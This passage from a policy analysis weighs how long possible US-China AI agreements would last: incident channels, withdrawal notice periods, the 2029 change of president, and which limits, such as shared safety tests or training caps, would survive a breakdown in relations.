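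Older channels have tended not to outlast the people who set them up. Hsiao recommended in May 2026 that the two governments revive something like the private channel between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. She also suggested reopening the consulates in Houston and Chengdu, which closed during Trump's first term. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies wrote in the same National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection that "high-level contact grinds to a halt without the impetus of presidential diplomacy". The incident channel could easily lapse too if it depends on Bessent and He Lifeng.

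A treaty would be firmer, though governments leave treaties too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2019, under Trump, it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in 1987. But both treaties had lasted about 30 years and required six months' notice of withdrawal. Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty, after less than three years.

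An AI treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which looks out of reach. But Trump and Xi could include the same six-month notice period for withdrawal in an agreement that doesn't need Senate approval. The notice would give the country that had complied some time to prepare, so it would lose less if the other withdrew.

### After January 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, about 25 months after the planned Miami meeting. If he and Xi signed a three-year AI limit there, roughly its last 11 months would fall under another president. Xi has no term limit. Trump's assurance in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem applied only while both men were in charge.

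Hsiao expects Beijing to hold back from large bargains on technology and Taiwan because it believes Washington will eventually return to competition. She writes that relations dependent on two leaders could "quickly return to volatility at a leader's whim".

In the game, one risky handover seems less damaging than constant instability. With the original payoffs and a 20 per cent chance of collapse in every other year, both countries would still comply before the presidency changes hands unless the chance of collapse in the handover year was above about 69 per cent. Both would have to believe that a deal that survived the handover would be fairly safe afterwards. Trump would also have to care about the years after he leaves office, which is not certain.

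Trump's successor could even be better for AI limits. Trump dislikes regulating AI, and a president who favoured regulation might keep an agreement on testing or military use that Trump had signed mainly for show. Democrats want stricter chip controls, but a president can restrict chip sales and still agree with China on how to test models. However, Beijing might treat new chip controls as a reason to abandon its other agreements with Washington.

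### Limits that could survive a breakdown

The limits most likely to last are those each country would want to keep even if the other stopped. An American AI laboratory that checks whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon protects Americans whatever China does. If the two countries agreed on common tests and later fell out over Taiwan, each could still go on using them. The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons has lasted into a new presidency for a similar reason.

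Some cooperation also leaves a permanent benefit. If American officials warn Chinese hospitals about a software flaw and the hospitals repair it, the repair remains even if relations later collapse. A training cap leaves much less lasting benefit, because both countries could keep building data centres while it was in force. If it ended suddenly, they might race with more chips than they had at the start.

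An incident channel takes few resources to maintain, but it is most useful in a crisis, when leaders are most tempted to close it. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The AI channel would be more likely to last if technical staff ran it and both governments agreed in advance to keep it open during disputes. Regular test messages would soon show if one side had stopped answering.

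A verified cap on training, or a halt on superintelligence, would be the least likely to last. Each country would have reason to keep either commitment only while the other complied, and either would need years of inspection before it was worth much. Governments could prepare for a cap with steps that are useful even without one, such as counting the chips in large data centres and testing ways to monitor training runs. Inspectors could build on that work if the politics later improved.
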